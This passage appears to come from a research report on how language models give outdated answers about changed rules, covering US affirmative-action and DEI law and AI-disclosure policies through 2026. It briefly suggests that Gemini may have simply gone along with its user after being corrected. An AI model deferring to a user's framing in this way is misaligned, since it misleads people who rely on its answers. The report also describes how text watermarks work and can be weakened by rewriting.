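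Some evidence goes against a long lag. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models with three rounds of the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about politics, religion and ethics. Each model estimated what percentage of people would choose each answer to 75 questions that appeared in all three rounds. For a question with *N* ordered answers, the match is:

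*alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)*

*W* is the average distance, counted in answer options, that the model's percentages would have to move to equal the real ones. If everyone surveyed chose the first of four answers and the model put 100% on the second, *W* is 1 and the alignment is 0.67. The models matched contemporary opinion best, so they don't seem stuck with the majority opinions of 15 years earlier. But the latest survey round finished in 2022, so the comparison would not show a lag of three or four years, which is the kind that matters for office attendance.

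Arbel recommends labeling each model with its training cutoff, retraining it, and avoiding its use where attitudes are changing fast. A label helps less than it seems to, since the stated cutoff can be years later than the text a model mostly reflects. Dated survey data may help more. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) combined language models with American opinion surveys from 1972 to 2021. It predicted well how people would have answered a question in years when the surveys skipped it, but its predictions were only modestly accurate for questions the surveys had never asked.

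## Affirmative action and corporate diversity programmes

The training text of the first ChatGPT ended in September 2021. At that time, American universities could count race in an applicant's favour, federal contractors had to take affirmative action, and many large employers were announcing diversity targets. Affirmative action means deliberate efforts to bring in people from groups that an institution has excluded or has few of. Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) usually refers to a wider set of programmes, from mentoring schemes to staff training.

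Universities have since lost that freedom, contractors no longer have that duty, and many companies have cut their programmes or talk about them less. Most of these changes have exact dates, unlike the shifts in remote work etiquette, but only some are settled. A Supreme Court ruling stands unless the Court overrules it, but a president can revoke an executive order, and a company can drop a programme and revive it a year later.

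| Date | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June 2023 | Supreme Court | Rules against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina |
| August 2024 to July 2025 | Ford, Molson Coors, T-Mobile and others | Announce cuts to diversity programmes |
| 21 January 2025 | President Trump | Ends contractors' affirmative-action duty and requires them to certify that their DEI programmes are lawful |
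| 21 February 2025 | Federal judge in Maryland | Blocks parts of Trump's January orders on DEI |
| 14 March 2025 | Federal appeals court | Suspends the judge's block |
| 5 June 2025 | Supreme Court | Rules in *Ames* that majority-group workers face the same test as others in discrimination claims |
| 6 February 2026 | Federal appeals court | Sets the judge's block aside |
| 26 March 2026 | President Trump | Orders a new anti-DEI clause in federal contracts |
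| 14 October 2026 | Federal judge in Maryland | Declines to block the clause but reads it narrowly |

Segal (2026), an employment lawyer, gives the dates of the court orders up to February 2026.

### Race in university admissions

In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court let a public law school consider race as one factor among many in admissions, accepting a diverse student body as a sufficient reason. *AI and Holistic Review* (2019), a paper on software for reading college applications, shows how people wrote about the law before ChatGPT. It presents Harvard's admissions method as the Court's own model for lawfully considering race.

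Twenty years after *Grutter*, the Court rejected Harvard's method in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (*SFFA*, 2023). Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to racial preferences, had sued Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The justices voted 6–2 against Harvard and 6–3 against North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure, and that their programmes relied on racial stereotypes, worked against some applicants and had no end point.

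In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor (2023) argued that the Constitution guarantees racial equality and allows race-conscious means of reaching it in a society that is not colour-blind. The American Association of University Professors, which had filed a brief supporting the universities, said the decision contradicted more than forty years of precedent. Whether or not the decision was right, an assistant that tells a student in 2026 that Harvard may give weight to her race is stating a rule that no longer applies.

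The limits of the ruling are easier to get wrong. The Court did not expressly overturn *Grutter*, as a summary on the legal site JD Supra notes, although Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in a separate opinion that it was effectively overruled. A test asking models whether the Court had overruled *Grutter* would therefore need a more careful answer key than one about *Roe*. Universities may also still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives.

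The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on university admissions did not decide anything about company hiring, which comes under a different part of civil rights law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that Title VII's wording closely resembles the law on universities, and opponents of diversity programmes have used that similarity in their arguments. An assistant's answer that describes the ruling as a ban on corporate diversity programmes is still incorrect.

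### The duties of federal contractors

Federal contractors' duty to take affirmative action came from Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson signed in 1965. President Donald Trump revoked that order in 2025 with Executive Order 14173, *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity*. He let contractors keep following the old rules for 90 days, until 21 April 2025, and told the Labor Department to stop holding them responsible for affirmative action.

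Contractors and grant recipients must now also certify that they run no DEI programmes that break federal anti-discrimination law. A knowingly false certification can lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government.

The administration argues that preferences by race or sex violate civil rights laws, undermine merit and stigmatise people who would have succeeded anyway. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Protects Civil Rights and Merit-Based Opportunity* (2025) calls the order the most important federal civil rights measure in decades. The city of Baltimore, an association of university professors and an association of campus diversity officers sued, arguing that the administration's terms were so vague that organisations would abandon lawful work rather than risk their funding.

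The judge in Maryland, Adam Abelson, thought the plaintiffs would probably win and blocked parts of the order and of a related one. The appeals court suspended his decision 21 days later, so "the courts have blocked it" was a correct answer only until then. The appeals court's final opinion, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), concerns a facial challenge, the claim that a rule is invalid as written and not just in a particular case. Chief Judge Albert Diaz reasoned that nobody has a free-speech right to break anti-discrimination law, so the government may ask people to certify that they obey it. The plaintiffs suspected that officials regarded every DEI programme as illegal. Diaz replied that the text of the order doesn't go that far, and that an organisation could sue if an agency misread the law in its case.

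The court upheld a requirement not to run illegal programmes but did not decide which programmes are illegal, which is the question employers want answered. As a result, an assistant has no short, correct answer to "Has Trump banned DEI?"

In March 2026 Trump went further with Executive Order 14398, *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires contractors to promise not to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities", which it defines as disparate treatment (the legal term for deliberately treating people differently) based on race or ethnicity.

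Diversity officers, professors and construction firms' associations asked Abelson to block this order too, and he refused in October. According to the National Law Review's *Court Refuses to Block Executive Order Barring ‘Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities’*, he thought the phrase might well have been unconstitutional without its definition, which limits it to intentional discrimination that federal law already forbids, and only in work done under the contract.

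The government won, but the challengers' lawyers said the ruling "defangs" the order, as Higher Ed Dive's *Judge declines to block Trump’s March anti-DEI order for federal contractors* reports. The challengers dropped their case two weeks later, also citing concessions by the government's lawyers, including that contractors may talk about historical racial disparities, according to the National Law Review's *Plaintiffs Voluntarily Dismiss Challenge to EO 14398*. Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., are separately challenging how agencies are carrying out the order, according to Law360's *States Seek Win Over Trump Admin In DEI Contracts Dispute*, and the government has asked the court to dismiss their case.

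The stated cutoffs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both fall after the March order but before Abelson's narrow reading of it. Without search, either model could easily describe the order as broader than it now is.

### Discrimination claims by majority-group workers

*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* began when Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, lost a promotion and then her post to gay colleagues. The federal appeals court that covers Ohio had an extra requirement for workers from a majority group, who had to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement because Title VII protects every individual in the same terms. It did not decide whether Ames had suffered discrimination, and sent her case back to the lower courts.

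Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who had dissented in the North Carolina case, wrote the opinion, so there was much less of a partisan divide over this change than over the ruling on admissions. The opinion also changed the law in only part of the country. An assistant that still describes the extra hurdle gives an outdated answer for Ohio, but for Pennsylvania, where the appeals court refused to adopt the hurdle in 1999, that answer would have been wrong in any year since then.

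### Companies that cut and companies that kept

Company programmes began to shrink before Trump returned to office. Ford's chief executive told staff in August 2024 that the company would leave an index that rates employers on gay and transgender inclusion, and Molson Coors announced similar changes a month later. T-Mobile said in July 2025 that it was dissolving its DEI roles. These dates come from *Smoke and mirrors?* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet Blaze Media that criticises Target, Molson Coors and others for still sponsoring Pride events. It quotes Allen Mendenhall, an adviser at the conservative Heritage Foundation, who sees the cuts as a correction by businesses that have started listening to their customers again.

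Other companies kept their diversity programmes. In early 2025, shareholders of Costco and Apple rejected proposals against these programmes by very large margins. *DEI Isn't Dead* (Hill, June 2026) reports research in which 80% of American organisations said they remained committed to inclusion. The figure is self-reported, and "committed" could mean many things.

Jacob Grumbach of Berkeley and Hanna Folsz of Stanford found no difference in stock returns or revenue between large listed companies that kept their diversity programmes and those that cut them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Trump’s pressure, companies that maintained their DEI programs did just fine* (2026). Grumbach concluded that the cuts had not been a business necessity. But companies chose whether to cut, and those with the most to lose from angering the government may have been the first to do so. In that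 case, the comparison would not show the losses they avoided by cutting.

IBM, PayPal, Accenture and Lockheed Martin have each settled False Claims Act allegations over their diversity programmes for between $17 million and $30 million, according to the National Law Review's *Defensible DEI in the New Enforcement Era*. Some of the settlements concern programmes from before 2025.

Companies' public statements are a poor guide to what they do. *DEI is dead…*, a post on the investor's blog klementoninvesting, describes a study of the social media feeds of the 20 largest companies in the United States and the 20 largest in Europe. The share of posts about DEI fell between 2024 and 2025, but many of the programmes continued without publicity. A model trained on those posts could wrongly indicate that the programmes had ended.

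Democrats made large gains in the elections of 3 November 2026, and one congressman declared that DEI was back. People who work in the field were more cautious. *After Democrats' midterm wins, some hope attacks on DEI will ease* (Florido, 2026) reports that Lily Zheng, a consultant, described relief among colleagues who had been working quietly. Shaun Harper of the University of Southern California expected no sudden reversal. Trump still controls the agencies that enforce his orders, and a White House spokeswoman called DEI policies "racist and destructive". *What the midterms could mean for workplace DEI programs* (Parisi, 2026) reports that experts advise employers to be cautious.

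### A judicial opinion by GPT-4

*A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (Fagan, 2025) contains the fullest published example of a model reasoning about the changed admissions law. After the 2023 ruling, Fagan, a law professor, tested a version of GPT-4 whose training text ended in September 2021.

Fagan told GPT-4 that it was a judge on the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. GPT-4 answered that it was not a judge but could help with legal questions. Fagan then described a case in which a university selects students with an algorithm that explicitly uses race as a variable. A student sues for racial discrimination, loses in the lower court and appeals. Fagan asked for an opinion deciding the appeal.

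GPT-4's draft named the parties Jane Doe and XYZ University and applied the law as it stood in 2021. It cited *Grutter* for the rule that a university may consider race if it has a compelling reason and uses means closely fitted to that reason, a requirement called narrow tailoring. The draft accepted diversity as a compelling reason but found that the university had not justified its means, because nobody could see how much weight the algorithm gave to race, and the race variable might work as a hidden quota. It reversed the lower court's decision and sent the case back.

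GPT-4 ruled for the student, as it should have under the 2023 *SFFA* ruling, but for a superseded reason. Its opinion would let the university return to the lower court, explain how the algorithm weighs race and perhaps save the programme, but after *SFFA* a better explanation of the algorithm would not help.

The case was also a poor way to distinguish the old law from the new, because the student already had a strong claim in 2021. The Court struck down another admissions system at the same university on the day it decided *Grutter*. That system, at issue in *Gratz v. Bollinger*, automatically added points for race. An algorithm with a race variable is much more like that points system than like a person reading a whole application. GPT-4 did not mention *Gratz*.

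Fagan next switched on a plug-in that gave GPT-4 access to the web and told it to use recent Supreme Court opinions, naming *SFFA*. GPT-4 agreed, and warned that its training had stopped in September 2021. The new draft cited *SFFA* but wrongly allowed the university to use race, whereas the draft written without web access had reached the right result for an outdated reason. A reader who checked only whether the opinion mentioned the latest case would have missed the error.

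Fagan explains this by distinguishing developmental data, which shapes the model in training, from non-developmental data, which a user or a search supplies in the conversation. He thinks a model that has only looked up a new case will very likely misuse it, and he expected a version trained after the ruling to state the law correctly.

One attempt at one case isn't enough to support that conclusion, and Fagan doesn't report which pages the plug-in found. A simpler explanation is that, if the plug-in returned little or nothing about the Supreme Court's decision, the model may have relied on earlier rulings in the same case. By September 2021 Harvard had won *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* twice, before a trial judge in 2019 and an appeals court in 2020, so GPT-4's training text would have described the case as upholding the use of race. An instruction that mentioned June 2023 and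 the outcome might have worked better.

Later evidence also suggests that outside text can correct a model. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on amended German statutes about twice as often when it could consult a dated collection of them. *Translating Legalese* (2023), a paper on automatic summaries of court opinions, includes a summary of *SFFA* that states the result correctly. But summarising a ruling is easier than applying it to new facts, as Fagan's example required the model to do.

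### Gemini and a case that never happened

In March 2024, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro four questions about university admissions for their paper *A Moral Imperative* (2024). The model's training text ended in early 2023, a few months before the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions.

Gemini first described the use of race as controversial and a matter for each college to decide. When pressed to choose a side, it favoured using race as one factor among many. Asked for the Supreme Court's current position, it replied that colleges could use race as one factor but not as a quota, and cited a 6–3 decision of 2020 called *Trump v. Texas*. That rule was outdated, and the decision does not exist.

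The same reply included the claim that in 2023 the Court would hear a case about Harvard that could have a significant effect, though the hearing had taken place in October 2022. A person who knew about the case, and knew that it was 2024, would have guessed that the answer might have changed.

Finally, the researchers told Gemini that in June 2023 the Court had prohibited the use of race, and asked again which side it would choose. It now supported race-neutral measures, such as outreach and financial aid. Puthumanaillam and colleagues take this as a sign that up-to-date information can correct a model. The model may also have gone along with what its user had just said.

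They count Gemini's change of side as an improvement because they use the law as a stand-in for human values, which doesn't work well in a contested case. The ruling changed what universities may do, but Sotomayor and many others did not change their minds about what universities should do. An assistant can be up to date on the law and still report that the country is divided.

Other studies are related to the subject but don't test whether models know the law. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a test in which a law professor asks a model whether to admit a student to a popular class. The researchers varied the student's race but not the grades to see whether the recommendation changed. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) uses *Ames* to test whether models can question a lawyer as a particular justice would. No published study seems to have asked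 models for advice on a company's diversity programme before and after these changes.

### May an employer reserve an internship for a minority group?

Suppose a manager at an Ohio manufacturer with federal contracts asks an AI assistant whether the company may offer a paid summer internship only to Black and Hispanic students. An answer in the style of 2021 might have been: "Yes. Many companies run diversity internships, the Supreme Court accepts diversity as a legitimate goal, and as a federal contractor you must take affirmative action." This answer is invented, but every part of it has a basis in what people were writing at the time.

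| Part of the answer | In 2021 | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal contractors must take affirmative action | True, but the duty did not require reserved places | Superseded in 2025 |
| The Supreme Court accepts diversity as a goal | True of university admissions, not of company hiring | Superseded for admissions in June 2023 |
| Many companies run diversity internships | True | True of fewer companies, and they advertise them less |
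| So the company may reserve the places | Doubtful | Still doubtful, and far riskier |

The conclusion was doubtful from the start because Title VII has banned racial discrimination in hiring and training programmes since 1965. The Supreme Court has allowed a narrow exception. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), it let Kaiser Aluminum reserve half the places on a craft training course in Louisiana for Black workers, who held only 5 of the plant's 273 skilled craft jobs but made up about 39% of the local workforce. The plan was temporary and still admitted white workers. An internship that excluded applicants by race, with no end date and no such imbalance to correct, would have been hard to defend in 2021.

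Since then the risk of defending it has grown. The chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, holds that employers may not use race even as a tiebreaker, and the agency's enforcement plan names fellowships and on-the-job training as targets, according to the National Law Review. Executive Order 14398 applies to training and "educational opportunities" that a contractor sponsors. On Abelson's reading, the order prohibits nothing new but adds penalties, since the company could lose its contracts and face a False Claims Act case.

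*Ames* makes less difference here because the extra hurdle it removed mattered to workers who had to prove an employer's motive from circumstantial evidence. A white student turned away from this internship could use the advert as direct evidence.

Neither *SFFA* nor *Ames* overruled *Weber*, but whether its exception would still protect a carefully limited plan will remain in dispute until the Court takes a case. Supporters of such plans can argue that an order which forbids only what the law already forbids does not affect plans that *Weber* allows. Opponents can argue that the Court's reasoning in *SFFA* leaves *Weber* with little support and that the text of Title VII never allowed the exception.

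Programmes open to everyone but aimed at particular groups are also disputed. The company could, for example, recruit at historically Black colleges or favour students who are the first in their family to attend university. Defenders call these race-neutral ways of widening the pool, like the measures Gemini listed. Critics suspect that some criteria stand in for race. Employment lawyers now warn companies against vague criteria such as "lived experience". They suggest that a programme open to all, with written, job-related criteria, is safer.

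An assistant can also be too strict. Liliana Garces of the University of Texas at Austin interviewed campus administrators who were carrying out the state's ban on diversity programmes. She told Florido that, for fear of accusations, they had stopped programmes the ban did not cover. An assistant that said "All diversity internships are now illegal" would repeat their mistake. In November 2026, it would do better to tell the manager that reserving the places by race is very likely unlawful and was already risky in 2021, and that the contractors' duty ended in 2025. It could add that an internship advertised widely and open to all applicants is legally much safer. Some states still require affirmative action of their own contractors, but obeying a state rule is no defence under federal law, so the manager needs a lawyer for that part.

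In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 lets employers take "positive action" for under-represented groups, which in some circumstances includes training schemes open only to those groups. An answer based on American law could therefore be wrong for a manager in Leeds.

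## Rules on using and disclosing AI-generated work

Unlike admissions policies and office manners, rules on handing in or publishing a chatbot's writing exist only because chatbots do. Within two months of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, a school system, a journal and a conference had each restricted its use. The training text of the model behind ChatGPT ended in September 2021, so that text could not cover the launch or the restrictions.

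The model's training text did cover older norms that seem relevant, such as the rules against plagiarism. These norms don't settle whether AI-generated text is allowed, because people drew opposite conclusions from them. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, argued that requiring "original" work already ruled out text written by ChatGPT, because that text is plagiarised from ChatGPT. Other journals also ask for original work, but Purdy's *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* found that every policy it studied except that of *Science* allowed AI-generated material.

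| Date | Who acted | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | New York City schools | Block ChatGPT on school networks and devices |
| January 2023 | ICML, a machine-learning conference | Bans text generated by language models for that year |
| 26 January 2023 | *Science* | Bans AI-generated text |
| March 2023 | US Copyright Office | Tells applicants to disclose AI-generated material |
| 18 May 2023 | New York City schools | Lift the block |
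| May 2023 | A federal judge in Texas | Requires lawyers to certify how they used AI |
| November 2023 | *Science* | Allows AI-generated text if authors declare it |
| 2025 | ICLR, another machine-learning conference | Requires authors to disclose significant use in papers for 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | European Union | Transparency duties begin |
| 2 December 2026 | European Union | Marking duty reaches systems launched before August |

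### Schools and universities

When New York City's school system, the largest in the United States, restricted ChatGPT, a spokesperson quoted by Fox News cited concerns about student learning and the accuracy and safety of the content. Four months later the schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the decision, as Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After 'Knee-Jerk' Ban* (2023) reports. Klein's *180 Degree Turn* (2023) reports that the city had announced an AI policy lab by October and that other districts had copied the original ban.

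The block was also narrower than a full ban. Banks wrote in Chalkbeat that schools could request access, as they could for YouTube and Netflix, and that the decision had led to more than 1,000 news articles since January. A model whose training text ended in March 2023 would have plenty of material on the ban but none on its end. This may be true of Gemini 1.0 Pro, the model that cited an invented Supreme Court case on admissions, because its cutoff is in early 2023.

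Universities have mostly moved to allowing AI use if students declare it. According to *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), most university documents that permit AI use require a declaration, but what students must declare varies widely. Hong Kong Metropolitan University and ZHAW, a Swiss university, ask for a list of each tool and its purpose. The University of Toronto and others ask for an appendix of prompts and outputs. A model that describes one university's requirements as the general rule would mislead students elsewhere.

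Students often skip declarations of AI use. At one British business school, 74% did not complete the compulsory declaration on their coursework cover sheet, though some of them may not have used AI. In a survey at a law faculty, 71% of 94 respondents said they don't disclose it when they use AI. If a student asks whether people usually declare their use of a chatbot, "many don't" may be accurate, but acting on it could get her into trouble.

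### Three rules at *Science*

*Science* has changed its rule more than once, so it shows how the error depends on when a model's training text ends.

The January 2023 rule covered text, figures, images and graphics. Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can't be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say* quotes it as saying that text from ChatGPT or any other AI tool "cannot be used in the work". According to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*, the journal's editors explained the reversal in November, calling their initial position "very restrictive" and saying they had wanted to wait until it was clearer which uses scientists would accept. *AI in Publishing*, a set of slides by two of the journal's editors, Vinson and Kmec, summarises the new rule, which lets authors use AI writing tools if they declare the version and the prompt,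 and requires an editor's permission for AI-generated images.

A later version is more detailed. The only source for it here is Manusights, a company blog, so these details deserve some caution. Authors declare AI drafting and translation in the acknowledgments, with the model's name and version, and describe any use of AI in the research itself in the methods section. They don't need to declare AI copy editing.

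Suppose a chemist in Seoul is preparing a paper for *Science* in December 2026. She has a chatbot translate two paragraphs from Korean and correct the grammar in a third, which she wrote in English. She asks an assistant that has no web search whether this is allowed.

| Training text ends | Probable answer | Against the later rule |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | No rule on chatbots, general advice on plagiarism | Misses the duty to declare the translation |
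| Between February and October 2023 | *Science* does not accept AI-generated text | Outdated and too strict |
| Early 2024 | Allowed if she declares the version and prompt | Roughly right for the translation, too strict for the grammar |
| After the later rule | Declare the translation, not the grammar | Right |

The first answer is too permissive and the second too strict, so a newer model can be wrong in the opposite direction from an older one. She could submit a paper that breaks the rules if she followed the first, or pay a translator she didn't need if she followed the second. If she followed the third, she would write one unnecessary sentence.

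GPT-4o's stated cutoff falls a month before *Science* ended its ban, so when it answered without search, its account of the journal's policy may have been outdated for as long as it was in ChatGPT. Claude 3 Haiku's stated cutoff also falls during the ban, but its coverage of news thins out around the time the ban began, so it may have little information about the ban. These are inferences from dates. OpenAI could have corrected GPT-4o in post-training, and ChatGPT could also search.

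A model may also overgeneralise from *Science* and claim that scientific journals ban ChatGPT, which was an overstatement even in February 2023. According to an MIT Communication Lab (2023) guide updated in November 2026, some publishers began with bans and others asked authors to request permission case by case, but most now allow generative AI as long as authors disclose it.

### Conference papers and peer review

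For its 2023 conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) prohibited text produced entirely by a language model but allowed authors to use one to polish their own writing. ICML's *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* says that the rule applied only to that year's conference and that the organisers expected it to evolve. They did not plan to run automatic checks, because they thought such text was hard to detect.

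ICML specified the year its ban on generated text covered, whereas pandemic advice rarely came with an end date. A model trained on ICML's clarification of the rule could have answered in 2024 that the conference banned generated text in 2023 and that authors should check the current rule. A model trained mostly on headlines about the ban would probably have left out the year and the exception for polishing authors' own text.

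The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) moved in the opposite direction when it introduced its policies on language models for its 2026 conference. According to the wording quoted in *ICLR 2026*, a forum post, authors must describe the model's precise role if it contributed significantly to the ideas or the writing. Papers that don't comply can be rejected without review. A model with a 2024 cutoff would have no record of this requirement.

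The rule also confused authors, some of whom asked whether correcting grammar counted. The quoted wording puts the disclosure in the main body of the paper, but the post puts it in the appendix. A model trained on both pages would have conflicting instructions from the same year.

*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR and 40% of those at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, although neither conference strictly enforced its policy. Nearly half of the ICLR statements also listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, the detail that survey participants considered least necessary. One statement about "writing and polishing" recurred across unrelated papers, a sign, according to the study, that some authors disclose only to comply. These authors may have copied a template or asked a chatbot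 to write the statement. If they used a chatbot, their papers contain some of the few published examples of what models write about disclosure.

Reviewers also have rules, which can differ within a single conference. For 2026, ICML ran a stricter policy that banned language models in reviewing, and a looser one. ICML's *LLM Policy* allowed reviewers under the looser policy to use a model to find related work or polish a finished review, but not to summarise the paper or judge its strengths. ICML chose two policies because its surveys found strong support for each. About 40% of respondents said they would be hampered without writing help, and might stop reviewing.

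ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that in March 2026 the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken the rules on LLM use they had agreed to. Nothing suggests that a chatbot had misinformed any of these reviewers. But whether a reviewer may use an assistant to polish a review depends on which policy the reviewer accepted, and that information isn't in the assistant's training data.

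### Court orders

Courts began making rules after lawyers filed briefs with invented citations, most famously in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from spring 2023. At the end of May, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered every lawyer appearing before him to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted against printed reports or a traditional legal database.

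Other courts disagreed about whether lawyers needed a special rule. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar certificate in November 2023 and dropped the idea in June 2024. Supporters of such orders want lawyers to stop and check before signing. Opponents reply that lawyers already have to verify their citations, however the brief was drafted. The Northern District of Texas, where Starr sits, has since added a disclosure requirement to its local rules. Canada's Federal Court has asked for a declaration of AI use since December 2023. Guidance issued to judges in England that month said that lawyers who use AI responsibly normally need not mention it.

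A model trained in early 2024 might therefore tell a lawyer in New Orleans that the appeals court requires a certificate. That answer wouldn't be outdated, because the rule never took effect. It would count as fabricated under the definition used for the dogs of Port Ellery, even though the model would be repeating a real proposal as if it were law.

### Copyright registration

American copyright law protects only works with a human author, and the Copyright Office's manual included this rule long before ChatGPT. A model with a 2021 cutoff could therefore have warned an illustrator that a purely machine-made picture might not qualify, but it could not have told her about the later duty to disclose AI-generated material.

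In February 2023 the US Copyright Office ruled on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from the image generator Midjourney, protecting the text and the arrangement of the pages but not the individual pictures. Its March guidance requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and explain what a person contributed. *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023), which compares early policies on AI-assisted writing, notes that the Office mentioned several ways to disclose, from a brief note to the exact AI-generated content. In January 2025 the Office added that writing prompts does not by itself make somebody the author of the output.

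In Britain, a 1988 law gives copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author to the person who arranged for its creation. The government has consulted on removing that provision.

### Marking and labelling in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes two duties, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. Providers, the companies that offer generative AI systems, must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must tell the public when they publish a deepfake or certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

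The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that the transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), describes how to meet them. But an amendment adopted on 8 July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems already on the market before 2 August. Newer systems had to comply from August. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are all among the older systems, according to Dagens PS's Swedish report *2 december* (2026).

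The question "By when must ChatGPT's output carry a machine-readable mark?" has had several plausible answers:

| Answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act before the amendment |
| 2 February 2027 | The proposal for the amendment, as described by Agent Liability EU |
| 2 December 2026 | The Act as amended |

The stated cutoffs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both fall before July 2026, so neither model's training text should include the adopted amendment. Without search, either could easily give one of the first two dates. The first is outdated, and the second, like the appeals court's certificate, was never in force. Search may not fix this quickly, because on 27 July, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Act stopped being "the text most guidance still describes".

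GeekWeek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* (2026), a Polish report, says that the marking duty excludes tools that only assist with standard editing, such as spell-checkers, and that nobody has to retroactively mark material from before August 2026. Dagens PS reports that published text needs no label if somebody with editorial responsibility has reviewed it, and that the labelling duty does not cover private individuals using AI outside work.

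An assistant that told a student in Budapest "EU law requires you to label your essay" would therefore be wrong. Any duty to declare AI use comes from her university. The law still affects her, because the chatbot's provider must mark the text the chatbot gives her. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian report, predicts that users will notice the change most in education, since students who hand in a chatbot's text are now much more likely to be caught.

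A text watermark biases the model's choice of words. For example, a secret key might divide the available words at each step into two equal halves, and the model would slightly favour one half. A detector with the key counts how many words come from the favoured half. Of 400 words in a human-written essay, about 200 would come from that half, give or take 10. A watermarked essay might have 260, an excess that is six times the usual variation and almost impossible by chance.

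If the student rewrites half of those words herself, the count falls to about 230. That is still suspicious, but about one innocent essay in 740 would score as high, so a university that checked 10,000 essays would wrongly flag about 13. Infostart says that rewriting the text, translating it into English and back, or running it through another model practically removes the pattern. That claim seems too strong for light rewriting, at least in this simplified scheme.

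### What models tell people about disclosure

No published study seems to test whether models give students, authors or lawyers the current disclosure rule, or whether they mention disclosure unasked. Researchers have concentrated on people rather than models. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reports that many writers don't know when to disclose or what a disclosure should look like, and suggests giving them templates. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) finds that publishers' policies give little guidance on how to write the statement or how much detail to include. Writers who are unsure could easily ask the chatbot they are already using.

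The nearest evidence on models comes from medicine. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. The models recommended seeing a professional in 85% of answers, but only 11% included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. They recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and carers, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. Advice to disclose AI use might also depend on who is asking, for example a student or a professor, but the study doesn't cover this.

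Whether an assistant should mention these rules unasked is debatable. People often don't know a rule exists, and a reminder takes only one sentence. But much of the help people want is light editing, which *Science* and the 2023 ICML rule both exempted, and an assistant often doesn't know where the text is going. Users would soon ignore a reminder that came with every small correction. It seems reasonable to expect one when the user names a destination that has such a rule, like a court or a journal, but not otherwise.

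A researcher could test this by giving each model the same rough page and asking it separately to rewrite the page for a personal blog, an ICLR submission and a brief in the Northern District of Texas. The score would depend on whether the reply mentions disclosure in the last two cases and states the rule correctly. A second round, asking directly about the rule, would separate models that lack the information from those that have it but don't mention it. The answer key would need a date for each rule, because next year's ICLR organisers can change theirs.

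## What harm outdated answers are known to have caused

A student who relies on last year's disclosure rule, or a tenant who relies on last year's statute, may come to no harm at all. The claim that an outdated answer harmed somebody has five premises, and all of them have to hold for the same person:

1. Someone asked a model about a norm.
2. The answer stated a superseded norm as current.
3. The person believed the answer.
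4. The person acted on it.
5. The result was worse than it would have been otherwise.

The visitor to Port Ellery asks about the beach, reads that it is closed to dogs, believes it, leaves her dog at home and misses a day out with it. If she had meant to leave the dog at home anyway, the fifth premise fails and the outdated answer did not harm her.

The premises also work as a multiplication:

*people harmed = people asking × share given a superseded norm × share of those who believe it × share of those who act on it × share of those who end up worse off*

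Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people ask about a law that has changed. If 5% get the old law, 60% of those believe it, half of the believers act on it and a tenth of those end up worse off, 150 people are harmed, or about one in 670 of those who asked. Few of them would ever learn that a chatbot's training text was the cause. So we can't conclude that outdated answers are harmless because few cases are recorded, or harmful because many people use chatbots.

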